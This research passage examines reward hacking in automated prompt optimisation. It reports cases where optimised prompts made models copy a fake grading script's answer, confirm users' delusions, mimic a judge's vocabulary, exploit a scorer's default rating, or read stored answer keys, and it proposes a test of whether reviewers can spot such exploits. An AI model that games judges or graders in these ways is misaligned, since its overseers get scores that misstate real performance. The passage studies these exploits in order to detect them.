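Singhal and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a judge to detect prompt hacking. It flagged 85.8% of TextGrad's prompts, 37.2% of those from their own optimiser, PrefPO, and 12.8% of the original, unoptimised requests. If the judge made false alarms at that last rate on the optimised prompts and missed no real cases, the true rates would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. The judge usually gave the same verdict three times in a row, but it could have repeated the same mistake. No person checked its verdicts on hacking.

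Sixteen researchers and engineers rated some of the prompts for readability, clarity of specification and ease of maintenance. Their agreement was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rating these qualities is different from spotting exploits, but the low agreement suggests that readers can reach quite different conclusions about the same plain text. Models can overlook exploits even when they are written out in full, as the trained model in SocioHack did when it reviewed its own strategies.

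### Exploits implied by innocent wording

In a few cases in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, the model that cleaned the prompts deleted the main description of the exploit but left wording that still encouraged it. In a version of Hinted MMLU where the hint was a fake grading script, one leftover line described the prompted model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, advice to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model confirm users' delusions with pseudoscience. Examples of exploitative answers can also encourage an exploit without any instruction.

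The model exploited the reward less often with these prompts than with the originals, but it still did so. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could notice the odd phrases. That is plausible for a line about a grading script, but advice on vocabulary is harder to judge because good prompts contain it too.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system in which a model judge decided whether the system's explanations matched a reference. One change to the prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects, which was measured separately, did not change, and this exposed the exploit. A reviewer reading the prompt would see a list of recommended terms, which would look like an ordinary style guide.

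GEPA itself has produced a more extreme case of harmless wording with a large effect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward to search for additions to a prompt that would make a model fail at mathematics without contradicting the task. The winning prompt included statements that honey never spoils, the Nile is the longest river and dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10% on the 30 problems of AIME-2025, with five attempts at each.

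The researchers read the answers and found that most ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. They had set out to find a damaging prompt, so this was not an accidental exploit. But a reviewer who judged the prompt by reading it would probably have considered the trivia pointless and approved the prompt anyway.

### Exploits that are not in the text

An evolved prompt shows at most what the search added to the model's existing habits, so it need not mention an exploit the model already uses. In an early version of Word Chain, Biddulph and Carroll asked the model to assess its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", and it often wrote no criticism. This already avoided losing points, so GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to do it. Biddulph and Carroll had to strengthen the request, asking for as many objections as possible, before the environment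 could test whether prompts reveal the exploit.

The exploit can also lie in the software around the prompt. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a search for instructions that would make a model rate code from 1 to 5 as experts do. One candidate replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder. The model then returned prose without ratings, and the scoring program silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search promoted the placeholder prompt.

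The constant can score better than a model that rates too generously. If experts rate three programs 2, 3 and 4, a model that answers 4, 4 and 5 is off by 1.33 points on average, while a 3 for every program is off by 0.67. Anyone who read this prompt would have seen that it was broken, but not why it scored well. A reader could miss a less drastic edit. If the program filled in each missing rating separately, renaming "robustness" to "reliability" in the output format would have the same effect on that rating and would look like a stylistic choice.

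Wahi also reports agents that scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, when their real success rate was 68%. A record of the agents' actions could show this even if their prompts did not. These accounts come from production systems, with pass rates from single runs and test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so they establish that such failures occur but not how often.

Programs are even harder to judge by reading. The faulty cache policies, for example, differed from sound ones by only five characters. In Wahi's experience, model judges overrate tidy structure and descriptive comments and underrate faults that appear only when code runs. His system still uses a model to review proposed edits, but it measures their effect separately because "no reading of a patch establishes how it will behave".

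### Parents alone or written feedback

The evidence for readable exploits comes from Targeted Sycophancy, where GEPA's operator received conversations together with their rewards. The operator could therefore work out which users the model should agree with and write that rule into the prompt, which begins with the stated aim of maximising reward.

An operator that is given only parent prompts, like EvoPrompt's, has no conversations to learn from, so it would be unlikely to write a rule about trusting users except by chance. It might write "adapt to the user's outlook", which could make the model agree more with believers, and selection would keep that wording if the score rose. Such an operator might find fewer exploits and exploit the reward less, but the exploits it did find would be harder to read. It is already hard to tell why some of EvoPrompt's best prompts scored well.

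Written feedback also gives reasons to doubt this prediction. It can reveal which words raise a judge's score, and copying them into the prompt produces the kind of exploit that looks like a style guide. It can also introduce errors. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) points out that small corruptions in scores or critiques can spread from one step of prompt optimisation to the next. An operator that receives no feedback can't pick up these errors through its prompt, although corrupted scores would still affect which parents it is given.

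Researchers do not appear to have tested this question. The comparison with TextGrad in *PrefPO* comes closest, because PrefPO's operator receives a losing prompt and written feedback but no numerical score. But TextGrad also uses written feedback, and the two methods differ in other ways. PrefPO edits only the losing prompt in each pair, and its prompts grew to 4.7 times their original length, compared with 14.7 times for TextGrad. Any of these differences could explain PrefPO's lower rate of flagged prompts.

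A direct test could use Biddulph and Carroll's environments and leave GEPA's selection unchanged. One group of runs would give the operator only the parent prompt, a second would add scores, and a third would also add the traces and comments. The experimenters would have to compare prompts that cause exploitation equally often, since a weak exploit may be harder to spot simply because it is weak. The readers should not know the flaw in advance. Some of the prompts they read should contain no exploit, so that the experimenters can count false alarms.
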